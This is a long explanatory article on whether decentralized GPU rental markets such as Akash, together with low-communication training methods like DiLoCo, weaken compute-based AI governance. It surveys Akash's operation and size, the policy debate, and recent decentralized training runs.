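# Whether decentralized GPU markets like Akash undermine compute-based AI governance

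## What compute governance relies on and what Akash rents out

Compute governance is policy that steers AI by monitoring, allocating or restricting compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Akash is an online market where anyone can rent graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of this work, from many independent owners. Some people argue that such markets, combined with training methods that need little communication between machines, let developers build powerful models beyond the reach of compute governance.

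### Why policymakers turned to chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and compute. People can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost, but compute requires hardware that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) builds the standard case for compute governance on this difference. It argues that control over compute lets governments see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do it, and enforce rules. This argument rests on four properties of compute.

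The first is detectability. Training a leading model often takes thousands of specialised chips in one large data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) puts the power demand of the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts, which is about what 80,000 households use. Grid operators, local planners and suppliers all notice a data centre of that size.

Compute is also excludable, meaning a seller or a state can keep it from someone. In 2022 the US government began requiring licences to sell Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips to China. No comparable step works for a trained model once its developer has put it online for download.

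Quantifiability matters because regulators need a number to write into a rule. Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs, and hardware speed in FLOP/s, operations per second. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. A cutoff like this is called a compute threshold. Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision common in training, and analysts often express a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same performance. A single H100 running at 40% of its peak would take about 800 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, while 3,000 of them would take about three months.

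Finally, few companies can make the chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced ones. A government that wants to influence the world's supply can therefore start with a few firms.

Sastry and colleagues recommended excluding small-scale compute from governance, partly to protect privacy, and listed evasion among the limits of their approach. A market of small suppliers therefore matters to their proposal mainly if users can combine enough of its GPUs to reach industrial scale, or if someone offers industrial-scale clusters on it.

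### How a job reaches a machine on Akash

Software Engineering Daily's *Akash Network* (2024) described Akash as a peer-to-peer market for unused computing capacity around the world, created by Overclock Labs, whose chief executive is Greg Osuri. Providers rent out hardware they own, and tenants pay to use it.

A tenant describes the job in a short file that specifies the container to run (a package that holds a program and everything it needs), the number and model of GPUs, the memory, and the highest acceptable price. The tenant posts this order to a blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain, and puts money in escrow. Providers with suitable hardware then bid for the job in a reverse auction, where competition among sellers pushes the price down. The tenant picks a bid, which need not be the lowest, and the ledger records a lease. The tenant then sends the job's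 details directly to the provider, the container starts on the provider's machines, and the escrow account pays the provider for as long as the lease runs. The blockchain handles only the contract and the payments.

Payments on Akash go through its own token, AKT. Javed (2026), writing in *Akash Network* on the project's site, explained that a scheme launched on 23 March 2026 uses a tenant's payment to buy AKT on the open market, then destroys the AKT in exchange for a dollar-denominated credit. The provider receives the credit and can convert it back into AKT, and both sides see stable dollar prices.

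Akash (2026) confirmed on 2 November that it would leave its own blockchain for Solana, a much larger one. Basis Desk's *Akash Network Approves 24-Month Migration to Solana* (2026), a machine-written news item, reports that 97% of the vote backed the move, which will take 24 months. The migration will put the contracts on a different ledger without moving the GPUs.

Overclock Labs has a larger role in Akash than the word "decentralized" might suggest, since it both develops the core software and finds customers. It asks holders of AKT to pay for the development work from a common fund, the Community Pool. Its *Core Engineering* (2026), for example, requested $292,581 for work in the second quarter of the year. Akash's *PIP Spot and Reservation Revenue Share Proposal* (2026) set out the fees Overclock Labs would keep on GPUs whose rental the fund subsidises: 10% of revenue from ordinary leases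 and 30% where a customer reserves capacity in advance. Part of the higher fee pays for direct sales.

### What "permissionless" means in practice

Akash's supporters call it permissionless, which is accurate at the protocol level. A tenant needs a funded crypto wallet but no one's approval, and a provider needs a machine and the software. In *Akash*, a review of 2025 on the project's site, Javed described a sign-up tool for providers that requires no knowledge of blockchains.

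Most newcomers, though, sign up in a more familiar way. The same review described tenants signing in with a GitHub or Google account and paying by credit card, and since September 2025 the free trial has required a card. In 2026 Akash split its web interface in two. Console manages the customer's wallet and bills a card, which leaves a record with a payment company. Console Air is for people who want to hold their own keys and host the interface themselves, and they may leave only a wallet address.

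The ledger is public, so outsiders can track leases, prices and hardware on Akash more easily than on a private cloud. But the ledger doesn't show who is behind a wallet or what a container computes, and the provider may not know either. Overclock Labs spent part of the second quarter of 2026 on confidential computing, which isolates a tenant's data in memory from the owner of the machine, and by July the feature was live on one provider. The same work included a system for verifying providers, which helps tenants tell good providers from bad ones but does not verify the tenants themselves.

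This arrangement weakens some of the four properties and leaves others intact. The GPUs on Akash come from the same few factories as other GPUs, so the supply chain is as concentrated as before. Exclusion gets harder because a buyer whom a chip seller would turn away can rent GPUs by the hour. Detection also gets harder if a developer can do without a single large data center. A regulator can still measure the compute on each lease, but may struggle to tell which leases belong to the same project.

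### How big is it?

Accounts of Akash's size differ by a factor of four or more, largely because they count different things.

Javed's review of 2025 reported "1,000+ GPUs deployed across the network", 60% of them in use on average, and $3.15 million spent by tenants during the year, up from $1.38 million in 2024. Overclock Labs' *PIP3.5 — GPU Capacity Maintenance via Provider Incentive Program*, a funding request from early 2026, gives a similar but cumulative figure of over 1,100 high-end GPUs brought on "to date" through the company's incentive programmes. In the same document, Overclock Labs warned that several of the contracts behind those GPUs were about to expire and that the machines would leave the network. It asked for $789,768 to keep or replace 120 of them for a year (24 H100s, 64 H200s and 32 A100s).

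In *Akash Network*, a review for the chip-analysis firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe trying to rent a single H200 and being unable to get either that or an H100. They then asked for consumer cards, waited a few hours for a bid on an RTX 4090, and gave up. They concluded that Akash was "basically not ready for any workloads". Heavy demand could explain the missing H200, since Overclock Labs reported peaks of 95% use among its best chips. Demand is a weaker explanation for the 4090, which was idle 44% of the time in the year to November 2025, according to the company's own figures. Some of the listed hardware may have had no provider ready to bid. This was one attempt by one team, and the review is undated, but its count of 64 providers fits late 2025.

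Akash averaged 334 available GPUs, 84 of them in use, across 58 providers in the first quarter of 2026, according to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, a machine-written summary of a report by the research firm Messari. The summary described this as a 57.5% fall in capacity from the previous quarter, which implies about 790 GPUs in late 2025. So "1,000+" was probably a cumulative total or a peak, and the fleet then shrank quickly, as the funding request had warned. On 23 June 2026, the network had 249 GPUs, 119 of them active, and 61 providers, according to indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT* (2026), a personal blog that drew on Akash's own data feed.

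But daily revenue rose over the same months, from $2,297 in February to $4,950 in May, according to Akash's fee proposal, as use of the subsidised GPUs rose from 59% to 72%. The May figure also gives a rough check on the June count. At $2.00 an hour, the rate Overclock Labs had budgeted for an H200, $4,950 a day pays for about 100 GPUs running around the clock.

Even if all 249 GPUs were H100s and worked together as smoothly as in a purpose-built data centre, they would need more than three years to reach 10^25 FLOP. The actual fleet includes consumer cards, so it would take longer. Many of the network's good chips may also have come through one identifiable company, rather than from scattered, anonymous owners with idle machines. If all 120 GPUs in the funding request were online in June, they made up nearly half of the network, and that company had arranged contracts for them with money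 from a common fund.

Akash's plans point towards larger blocks of capacity. In November 2026, Overclock Labs' *Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward Trading to AI Compute* announced contracts that let developers and companies secure GPUs for a future date. Such contracts can give suppliers a reason to bring in new hardware, though the announcement is too recent for any count of capacity to reflect it.

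### What runs on it

Much of the growth that Akash advertises is in inference, which means running models that are already trained. AkashML, launched in November 2025, lets a developer pick an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) and send it requests without handling containers or leases. Javed's report on the first quarter of 2026 said that AkashML was processing 1.7 billion tokens (word fragments) a day through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many suppliers. AMBCrypto's *Akash AI model fuels AKT's 17% rally* reported a record of 6.58 billion in 24 hours. The lower figure is about 20,000 tokens a second, spread over many small requests that separate machines can answer independently.

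Homenode lets people supply GPUs to Akash from their homes. Akash (2026) opened early access to the beta on 25 February for owners of RTX 4090 and 5090 cards, which are high-end gaming GPUs, and Javed's report also lists the RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card. Akash designed Homenode for inference. If it grew large, it would put AI hardware in places that no data-centre registry covers, but the core team was still testing it in spring 2026.

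### Markets, decentralized training and distributed training

Discussions of this subject often run together three activities that share some technology and little else.

Akash is a decentralized GPU market. It matches owners with customers, and what the customers do with the machines is their own affair.

Decentralized training means training one model on hardware that many independent parties contribute over the internet. Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Pluralis and Templar work on this. Kryś and colleagues noted that by 2025 Prime Intellect and Nous had trained models of around 10 billion parameters on GPUs on different continents. They define the term strictly, requiring that no central entity coordinate the work, and conceded that no training protocol was yet fully decentralized. In practice, the label covers projects in which a company still organizes the run while others supply some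 of the machines.

Distributed training, in their terms, means that a large laboratory trains one model across several of its own distant sites under central coordination. They give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example and contrast it with Grok 3, which xAI trained at a single site. Laboratories usually spread training out because several smaller sites are easier to power than one enormous one, but the model is still trained by a single company with a known address.

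The confusion matters because it makes a list of GPUs for rent look like a supercomputer. To train one model on many machines, developers commonly give each node (a self-contained machine or group of machines) its own copy of the model and a share of the data. The nodes must then keep combining their updates, which in ordinary training happens after every step. For a model of 10 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, each exchange moves at least 20 gigabytes. That takes under half a second on a fast data-centre link of 400 gigabits a second, but close to three minutes on a good home or office connection of one gigabit a second, leaving the GPUs idle most of the time. Low-communication methods cut this traffic, often by a factor of up to 500 according to Kryś and colleagues, but a lease does not include the software for them, so a tenant would have to supply and run it.

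Each lease on Akash binds a tenant to one provider, and in June 2026 the network averaged about four GPUs per provider. Someone who wanted several hundred GPUs would have to sign many leases, connect different kinds of machines in different places, and deal with any that dropped out. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange whose news page covers Akash favourably, observed that independent jobs adapt well to such a market while long training runs take more effort to organise. Until 2026, even machines sitting side by side were difficult to combine. Overclock Labs wrote that Akash could not host jobs across several GPU machines if they depended on InfiniBand, the fast cabling common in AI data centres, and it spent 78 hours of engineering time that spring adding support. The change lets a provider who already owns a well-connected cluster rent it out as one, but it does not connect hardware from different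 providers.

A tenant could still rent GPUs from a dozen providers on Akash and use decentralized-training software to run them as one cluster. The case that Akash opens a gap in compute governance therefore depends heavily on how well that software works.

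## The main views on whether decentralized compute is a gap

Some writers think this software is opening a gap in compute governance that will keep widening. Others expect the gap to stay small as long as frontier models, the most capable of their day, need enormous amounts of compute. A third group, which includes Akash's founder, wants central control over compute to weaken. Most of the debate is about how developers train models, and few participants have a rental market in mind.

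### The gap is real and growing

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made an early version of this case in autumn 2024, in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, on Hyperdimensional. By "decentralized training" he meant any run that spans several data centres, even if one company owns them all. His argument has four premises:

1. Legislators use training compute to pick out powerful models. They tend to use the same test in know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which would require data centres to establish who their large customers are.
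2. No compute threshold stays right for long. Compute gets cheaper, so a fixed threshold catches more and more small companies. If legislators raise it, developers soon reach the same capabilities with less compute and fall below it again.
3. If a developer can train one model across many sites, each site may handle too little of the run to trigger the rules.
4. Almost everyone in AI research wants training across sites to improve. Large companies want to get around local power shortages, startups and universities want to pool their machines, and Chinese developers want to make the most of the chips that export controls leave them.

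Ball concluded that a threshold works as a stopgap, for instance to get the four largest developers talking to the government, but that lasting regulation needs a different basis.

His point that thresholds go out of date would hold even if each developer used a single data centre. He noted that some models with 8 billion parameters matched the original GPT-4 on key benchmarks within 18 months of its release, and he put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters. He also pointed to OpenAI's o1 models, which give better answers when they have more time to reason. A threshold on training compute doesn't capture that gain, and he thought o1 would probably have fallen outside SB 1047, a vetoed California bill on frontier models.

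The claim about dividing a training run is weaker, and Ball acknowledged it was "not obvious" that the scenario would ever be possible. He wrote that nobody knew whether one run could span data centres with different owners or different kinds of chips, and a run on Akash would face both difficulties. The shared incentives don't settle the question either, because a large company wants to connect its own big sites over dedicated fibre, which is easier than connecting strangers' machines over the internet. But Kryś and colleagues pointed out that the same technical advances serve both purposes, so some progress should carry over.

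Kryś and colleagues also identified risks if these methods keep improving. One is compute structuring, which means splitting a training run into smaller jobs so that no supplier or regulator sees its full size. They judged that low-communication training makes this significantly more feasible, but were unsure how likely anyone is to try it. Suppliers would probably have to share information with each other to notice it, and the researchers described work on KYC and monitoring as too slow.

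*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the same weakness in more technical detail. Regulators could use the records of chips, hours and network use that cloud companies already keep for billing, but each company's records cover only its own machines. Researchers have also built software that recognises AI training from signals such as power and network use. It was 95% accurate in one set of tests, but its accuracy falls when a developer spreads the training over several providers.

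Another risk on the list is that capabilities spread to more people. Groups without a large data centre could pool their hardware to train strong models or improve existing ones. Kryś and colleagues thought scattered hardware was especially well suited to post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model's skills, because machines can do much of that work while communicating little with each other. They expected this route to matter most if companies that now release open-weight models stop doing so.

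Detection would also be harder, since governments would have fewer very large sites to look for. The last risk is that a dangerous model would be harder to shut down. Even an open-weight model needs expensive hardware to serve many users, and that hardware is mostly in data centres, whose operators a government could approach. In a true peer-to-peer network, machines coordinate directly, new ones join without anyone's approval, and the rest carry on when one fails, so a government would have no obvious operator to order to stop. This risk was a forecast, since no such training network existed yet.

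Kryś and colleagues took no position on whether decentralized AI is good or bad overall. They thought governments might not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defences against misuse are good enough. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) argued that developers may soon be able to train at frontier scale without a large data centre. Rahman was more insistent than Kryś and colleagues that regulators should change their rules to cover that case.

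### The gap is small for now

The reply came in March 2025 from Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, whose headline ends with the word "yet". It drew on interviews with Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who both worked on the standard case for compute governance with Sastry, and with Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI. The argument runs as follows:

1. Frontier training takes a vast amount of compute, and each generation of models will probably need more. Spreading the work over several places doesn't reduce the total.
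2. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity for it, even if one adds up all their sites.
3. Governments can watch a dozen companies. They can follow chip purchases, and cloud companies already know which customers rent large amounts of compute.
4. A crowd of small owners can't take the place of those companies, because the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier training.

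Although Kryś and colleagues listed risks, they accepted the point about total compute. They think low-communication training changes how developers can use compute but does not reduce how much they need. They expected the largest cloud companies to stay ahead, partly because those companies can quickly adopt any method that proves useful to others. The best hardware is also too expensive for most people, since very fast memory often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. They therefore expected export controls on chips to stay relevant for the foreseeable future.

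Heim and Pilz also argued that a frontier-scale network of data centres would be hard to build in secret, because the sites would still be large and connecting them would take fibre-laying projects that are easy to spot. This argument works well against someone who builds new data centres, but less well against someone who rents existing machines and trains over ordinary connections. In the second case, it depends on Erdil's judgement that frontier training over the internet is "almost impossible". Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) noted that many proposals for monitoring AI likewise assume internet training will stay far behind the frontier.

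Even if governments can watch the big cloud companies, a customer might escape notice by dividing a training run among them. Transformer reported a proposal for the companies to share information so that such a customer would stand out. Four months later, Kryś and colleagues still saw too little progress on it.

The article included the "yet" because of reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. The chips exchange updates less often than in ordinary training, so developers can spread the work more easily. If this kind of training became a large part of building a model, frontier developers might no longer need the big sites and fibre links that make them easy to monitor. Erdil called the effect highly uncertain. By December 2025 Epoch AI was describing such training as increasingly prominent, which weakens the article's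 reassurance.

### What the advocates of compute governance conceded

Sastry and colleagues had made many of these points in 2024, in their section on limitations. They wrote that compute governance works better when a given capability takes a lot of compute, compute is expensive, and using a lot of it requires a large data centre. They thought long-run trends were slowly weakening all three conditions. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations a developer needs, and better chips reduce the price of each operation. Major progress in communication-efficient training could let developers split a training run of the same size among several smaller data centres, which would make it harder for regulators to tell which sites matter. They concluded that every year developers can reach a given level of performance with "less, cheaper, and more decentralized compute", which is somewhat harder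 to govern.

They said that how much this matters depends on whether the danger lies in relative or absolute capability. If the main worry is whichever model is most capable at the time, only a few developers will be able to build it as long as more compute keeps producing better models, and governments can regulate those developers through their compute. If the worry is instead a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help design a pathogen, more people will reach it each year whatever happens at the frontier.

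Sastry and colleagues wrote that the more reassuring half of this answer might not hold if extra compute stopped improving results or if decentralized training became feasible. They added in a footnote that decentralized training at a given level of capability would probably still be "enormously resource-intensive".

They also gave examples of risks that need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outperformed humans at its task but took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. Another group of researchers needed one GPU and $200 to undo the safety training of Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 Chat. By contrast, Sastry and colleagues estimated that a customer would have to pay a cloud company at least $100 million for 10^26 operations, so a rule aimed at customers that large would not affect someone spending $200.

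In their section on limitations, Sastry and colleagues wrote only one thing about weaker chips, which is that people without access to high-end hardware have a reason to use larger quantities of lower-grade hardware. In their later discussion of safeguards, they wrote that nothing fundamental prevents training a model on many linked gaming GPUs, either in one cluster or across the internet, although they considered the massively decentralized version technically infeasible at the time. They thought the loss of performance might not deter a motivated actor. If so, governments might have to rely more on tools other than compute governance.

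Sastry and Heim, two of the field's main advocates, and their co-authors still recommended leaving consumer hardware alone. They accepted that many capabilities, including risky ones, will in time be within reach of what they called "ungovernable" compute, and proposed using the more powerful, governable compute to develop defences before that happens. They already expected compute governance to become much less effective, and valued it partly because it gives time to prepare.

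This means the two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both can be right about the same trend, because Heim and Pilz were discussing the frontier, which keeps moving, while Ball was discussing numbers written into law, which stay the same until legislators change them.

### Weaker central control is desirable

Greg Osuri, Akash's founder, starts from a different worry. He thinks a handful of cloud companies already have too much power, and he presents Akash as a remedy. His public case comes down to four claims:

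1. A few companies control the cloud, and their customers have little say over prices or over which ideas succeed.
2. An open market without gatekeepers gives users and suppliers a share of ownership and control.
3. Energy limits the growth of AI, and many small sites can use power that one giant site can't.
4. Infrastructure spread over many places is more resilient.

In Blockworks' *Cloud computing is operated by an anti-competitive oligopoly, says Osuri*, Osuri said everyone pays a "cloud tax" without noticing, which he put at half of what people spend on online subscriptions. He wanted an "open, transparent, permissionless layer" instead, in which people have some ownership and sovereignty. He said Overclock Labs may offer guidance on prices but will never set them.

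The energy argument became more prominent in 2025. In a talk at a machine-learning conference, *Distributed Computing Architectures as a Solution to AI's Energy Crisis*, Osuri cited estimates that AI will use 600 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2040, and proposed small modular data centres that can connect to renewable power. *Decentralized Infrastructure Allows America to Compete on AI* (Osuri, 2025) argues that the United States could fall behind China for lack of energy and infrastructure, and that distributed systems would help it keep its lead. On a podcast that Neo News Today summarised, Osuri discussed using homes as energy nodes for AI.

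Osuri has also made his case in Washington. The Block's *Akash founder Greg Osuri on DePIN's appeal to mainstream users* (2024) reported that Akash had formed an advocacy group with a competitor, InFlux Technologies, because they wanted regulators to treat physical infrastructure networks separately from other crypto projects, such as decentralized finance. So Osuri is asking for separate rules, a more moderate position than the word "permissionless" might suggest.

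The founders of Gonka, a decentralized network for running AI models, similarly argued in a Fortune commentary (2026) that an open network doesn't have to beat the largest cloud companies, only make them optional, which puts "a ceiling on the power any single actor can extract". *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), a technical paper, goes further. It accepts the analysis by Sastry and colleagues of why compute is governable but draws the opposite conclusion, presenting decentralized training as a way to attack "this bottleneck directly".

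All these people have something to sell, but others share their worry about concentrated power. Sastry and colleagues warned that governments with more control over compute could use it to suppress dissent, and that companies could try to capture the regulator. Remote off-switches in chips could create security holes. Sastry and colleagues also raised the sceptics' point that digital technology has driven growth largely because most computing is "permissionless". Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) wrote more bluntly in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that "some things are better ungoverned." Kryś and colleagues saw another benefit in decentralized methods, which could let people train a model on private data without handing the data to a central company.

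Of Osuri's four claims, only the one about ownership and control conflicts with compute governance, and then mainly at industrial scale. The energy claim supports spreading hardware out, which large companies already do with their own sites, and checking customers' identities would not reduce the power available to the network. The same reasoning largely applies to the resilience claim. On price, Osuri told Blockworks that low-demand hardware on Akash cost about 80% less than on services like Amazon's, while H100s cost more than one would normally expect.

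Kembery (2024) raised a philosophical objection in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge master's dissertation, arguing that giving more people a tool doesn't make it democratic. Democracy is a way of making decisions together, and a democratic public might well decide to restrict a dangerous tool. Ball would probably give a practical answer. He compared attempts to control AI development with the war on drugs, and expected them to push much of that development out of sight.

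### Which arguments apply to a rental market

Governance papers rarely discuss Akash by name, but Kembery's dissertation does. In mid-2024 Kembery counted 85 A100 GPUs available on Akash, against perhaps 5,400 at a mid-sized AI company such as Stability AI, and concluded that decentralized networks did not yet play a significant role in AI. Kembery thought that if these networks grew, governments would know less about who was developing what, and malicious users could rent GPUs to build small models or train existing ones further for a particular purpose. Kembery doubted that Akash would adopt know-your-customer (KYC) checks, and thought that customers who care about privacy might move to another market if it did.

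Kembery proposed that researchers first establish who uses these markets, what they run, and whether they come for anonymity or just for low prices and short contracts. If the markets add no real risk, which Kembery thought might be true in 2024, regulators should avoid overregulating them. If they do add risk, the markets could ask for identification only from customers who rent more than a certain amount of compute.

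The argument about falling compute needs applies to Akash more directly than the other arguments about training in general. Someone who needs a single GPU to fine-tune a model can rent one there today, without decentralized-training software. But the same person could use an ordinary cloud or a good gaming PC, so Akash makes an existing problem only slightly worse.

Compute structuring partly applies to Akash because dozens of providers supply its compute and each sees only its own leases, much as Ansari described for separate cloud companies. A tenant would still need software to join the machines together, and Akash's small size limits how much compute a run could use.

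The worry that decentralized compute can't be shut down mostly doesn't apply to Akash, because each job runs on a particular provider's hardware and that provider can switch it off. A peer-to-peer training network could rent machines through Akash and replace any it lost, but it could do the same with machines from any other source.

The reassuring arguments are also somewhat weaker when applied to decentralized markets. Heim and Pilz relied on cloud companies knowing who their big customers are, whereas a provider on Akash may see only a wallet address. Their argument about scale still holds, because a market can only rent out chips that somebody has bought, and the big companies own most of the capacity that frontier training needs.

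People who see a serious gap and those who don't therefore disagree on two factual questions: whether developers can train a frontier model on GPUs that many independent owners connect over the internet, and whether export controls and cloud rules cover the people who rent those GPUs out. Osuri's argument depends less on the answers because it is mainly about who should control compute.

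## Whether GPUs connected over the internet can train a frontier model

Machines connected over the internet have trained a language model with 72 billion parameters, using about a thousandth of the compute that went into Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025. Engineers have largely worked out how to train over slow connections. Gathering enough good chips is harder, and Akash has far too few to train a frontier model.

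### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. At each step, the software runs a batch of text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted it, and calculates a change to every parameter. Nodes that share the work must average their changes before any of them can start the next step.

Each update to a model of 10 billion parameters contains 10 billion changes. At a compact 8 bits per change, that comes to 80 gigabits. Links between machines in an AI data centre carry up to 3.2 terabits a second (Jaghouar, Ong et al., *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, 2024), so they can send the update in a fortieth of a second. At a typical home upload speed, which Epoch AI puts at 60 megabits a second, sending it takes about 22 minutes.

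When Jaghouar and colleagues trained a model of this size, a machine with eight H100s took about 23 seconds per step. On a home connection, it would then wait 22 minutes before the next step, leaving it idle 98% of the time. Epoch AI calculated that training DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about 5,000 years at 60 megabits a second with full-precision updates after every step.

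Ordinary training is also fragile because it waits for every node. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) notes that Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A data-centre operator can replace the faulty machine and restart from a saved copy of the model. Over the internet, volunteers may leave every few minutes, and a run that restarted each time would make little progress.

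### How DiLoCo cuts the traffic

Low-communication training lets each node work alone for longer. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *DiLoCo* (2023). One round goes as follows:

1. Every node starts from the same copy of the model, with parameters θ, and has its own share of the data.
2. Each node trains its copy alone for H steps. Node i ends up with parameters θ_i.
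3. Each node works out how far its parameters have moved, θ − θ_i.
4. The k nodes average these differences: Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θ_i).
5. An "outer" update uses Δ to change the shared model. It also carries over some of the direction of earlier rounds, which improved results in tests. Every node then receives the new model and starts again.

Ordinary training needs an exchange after every step, while DiLoCo needs one every H steps. Douillard and colleagues set H at 500, so 64,000 steps took 128 exchanges. At that setting, the machine on the home connection would work for about 190 minutes between 22-minute waits, which would keep it busy about 90% of the time.

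The method is not mathematically equivalent to ordinary training, because the copies of the model diverge between exchanges. In the original test, eight nodes training a model of 150 million parameters did slightly better than ordinary training with the same compute. But the largest model in the paper had only 400 million parameters, so the result was weak evidence about how the method would work for frontier models.

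Later projects also shrink each exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026) describes dividing the changes into blocks of up to 4,096 and sending only the 64 largest in each block. Each change sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a full block needs 896 bits instead of 131,072 at full precision, a 146-fold reduction. The node keeps the unsent changes and adds them to the next round. With 30 local steps between exchanges, the total reduction is about 4,400-fold. Another technique, streaming, sends the model in pieces while the nodes keep training, which avoids much of the remaining wait.

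All these methods require each node to hold the whole model, which rules out most home GPUs once the model is large. Pluralis, the company behind *Agora*, instead gives each node a few of the model's layers. Each node must pass its intermediate results to the next for every batch, so Avraham and colleagues had to compress those results about 100-fold. Epoch AI pointed out that this approach suits larger models, because doubling a model's width doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation.

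### What distance costs

*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston et al., 2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary training at many model sizes. With eight nodes, DiLoCo's error in predicting unseen text was 3.9% higher than ordinary training's for a model of 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. At 10 billion parameters, the error was slightly lower than ordinary training's with two nodes and 0.3% higher with four. The increase in error therefore grows with the number of nodes and shrinks as the model gets larger.

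Epoch AI calculated from these results that training on eight nodes instead of one hurts performance about as much as cutting training compute 1.5-fold, and that 10,000 nodes would need roughly six times as much compute as a data centre to get the same result. The experiments stopped at eight nodes, so the figure for 10,000 is a long extrapolation.

Charles and colleagues also simulated how much bandwidth it would take to train a model with 405 billion parameters. To keep the chips busy half the time, ordinary training needs links of about 126 gigabits a second, while DiLoCo with H at 300 needs 0.7. A good office connection can provide that, but the simulation assumed that each step takes 26 seconds, which at that model size requires a large cluster at every node. The result therefore applies better to data centres linked over ordinary connections than to scattered GPUs.

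Google has gone furthest in that direction. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush et al., 2026) describes a method that lets nodes train without waiting for one another. A central program merges whatever updates have arrived, and nodes that fall behind catch up later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could also drop failed machines. Quality matched ordinary training in models of up to 9 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2026) then trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. This was distributed training run entirely by one company, but the method tolerates slow nodes and mixed chips, which decentralized projects also have to handle.

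### The training runs so far

A common rule estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. The table applies it to four decentralized runs.

| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^22 | Approved participants |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9×10^23 | Approved participants |
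| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8×10^23 | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6×10^22 | Anyone with suitable hardware |

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100s across three continents for 42 days. The nodes computed for 38 minutes between data exchanges. A typical exchange took under two minutes when all the nodes were in the United States and nearly eight when they were spread around the world. Even then, the nodes were computing 83% of the time.

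Covenant-72B did better with a model seven times the size, pausing for 70 seconds after every 20 minutes of work. Participants needed no approval. Software tested whether each participant's update reduced the model's error, and merged up to 20 updates a round. But each participant was expected to have at least eight B200s, which are newer and faster than H100s, so this was a network of small professional clusters. They also exchanged updates through a storage service run by Cloudflare, a large internet company.

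On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Lidin and colleagues measured 67.1% for Covenant-72B and 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on about twice as much data. Consilience 40B scored 24.2%, about what guessing would give. Covenant-72B showed that an open network can produce a competent model, but the Llama model it slightly outscored dates from 2023.

Pluralis-8B is a better test of training on ordinary people's hardware. Over 40 days, 330 nodes contributed, mostly consumer GPUs, and the run continued even though nodes left 607 times. Avraham and colleagues reported that it was 63% as efficient as an H100 cluster. The network processed about 170,000 tokens a second, roughly what 22 H100s running at 40% of their peak would process for a model of this size.

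Some later announcements describe larger models but not necessarily larger training runs. *Orion-100B* (Cruz) describes an early run of a 100-billion-parameter model split across single A100s, at about 65% of data-centre speed. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos' Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* called it the largest decentralized run ever announced and said it used 48 GPUs. At the 30% utilisation Cruz reported, 48 A100s would need more than three years to match the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

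The network behind Covenant-72B also planned to train a trillion-parameter model, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). If that model used all its parameters for every token and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, training would take 1.2×10^26 FLOP. A sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, would need much less.

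Training can also be open to the public without being decentralized. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a sparse model that uses 23 billion parameters at a time and trains on 18 trillion tokens. This takes about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife donated the compute.

### How far behind the frontier

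In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized training runs had used between 6×10^22 and 6×10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute used to train frontier models such as Grok 4. But the compute used in decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends held, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years.

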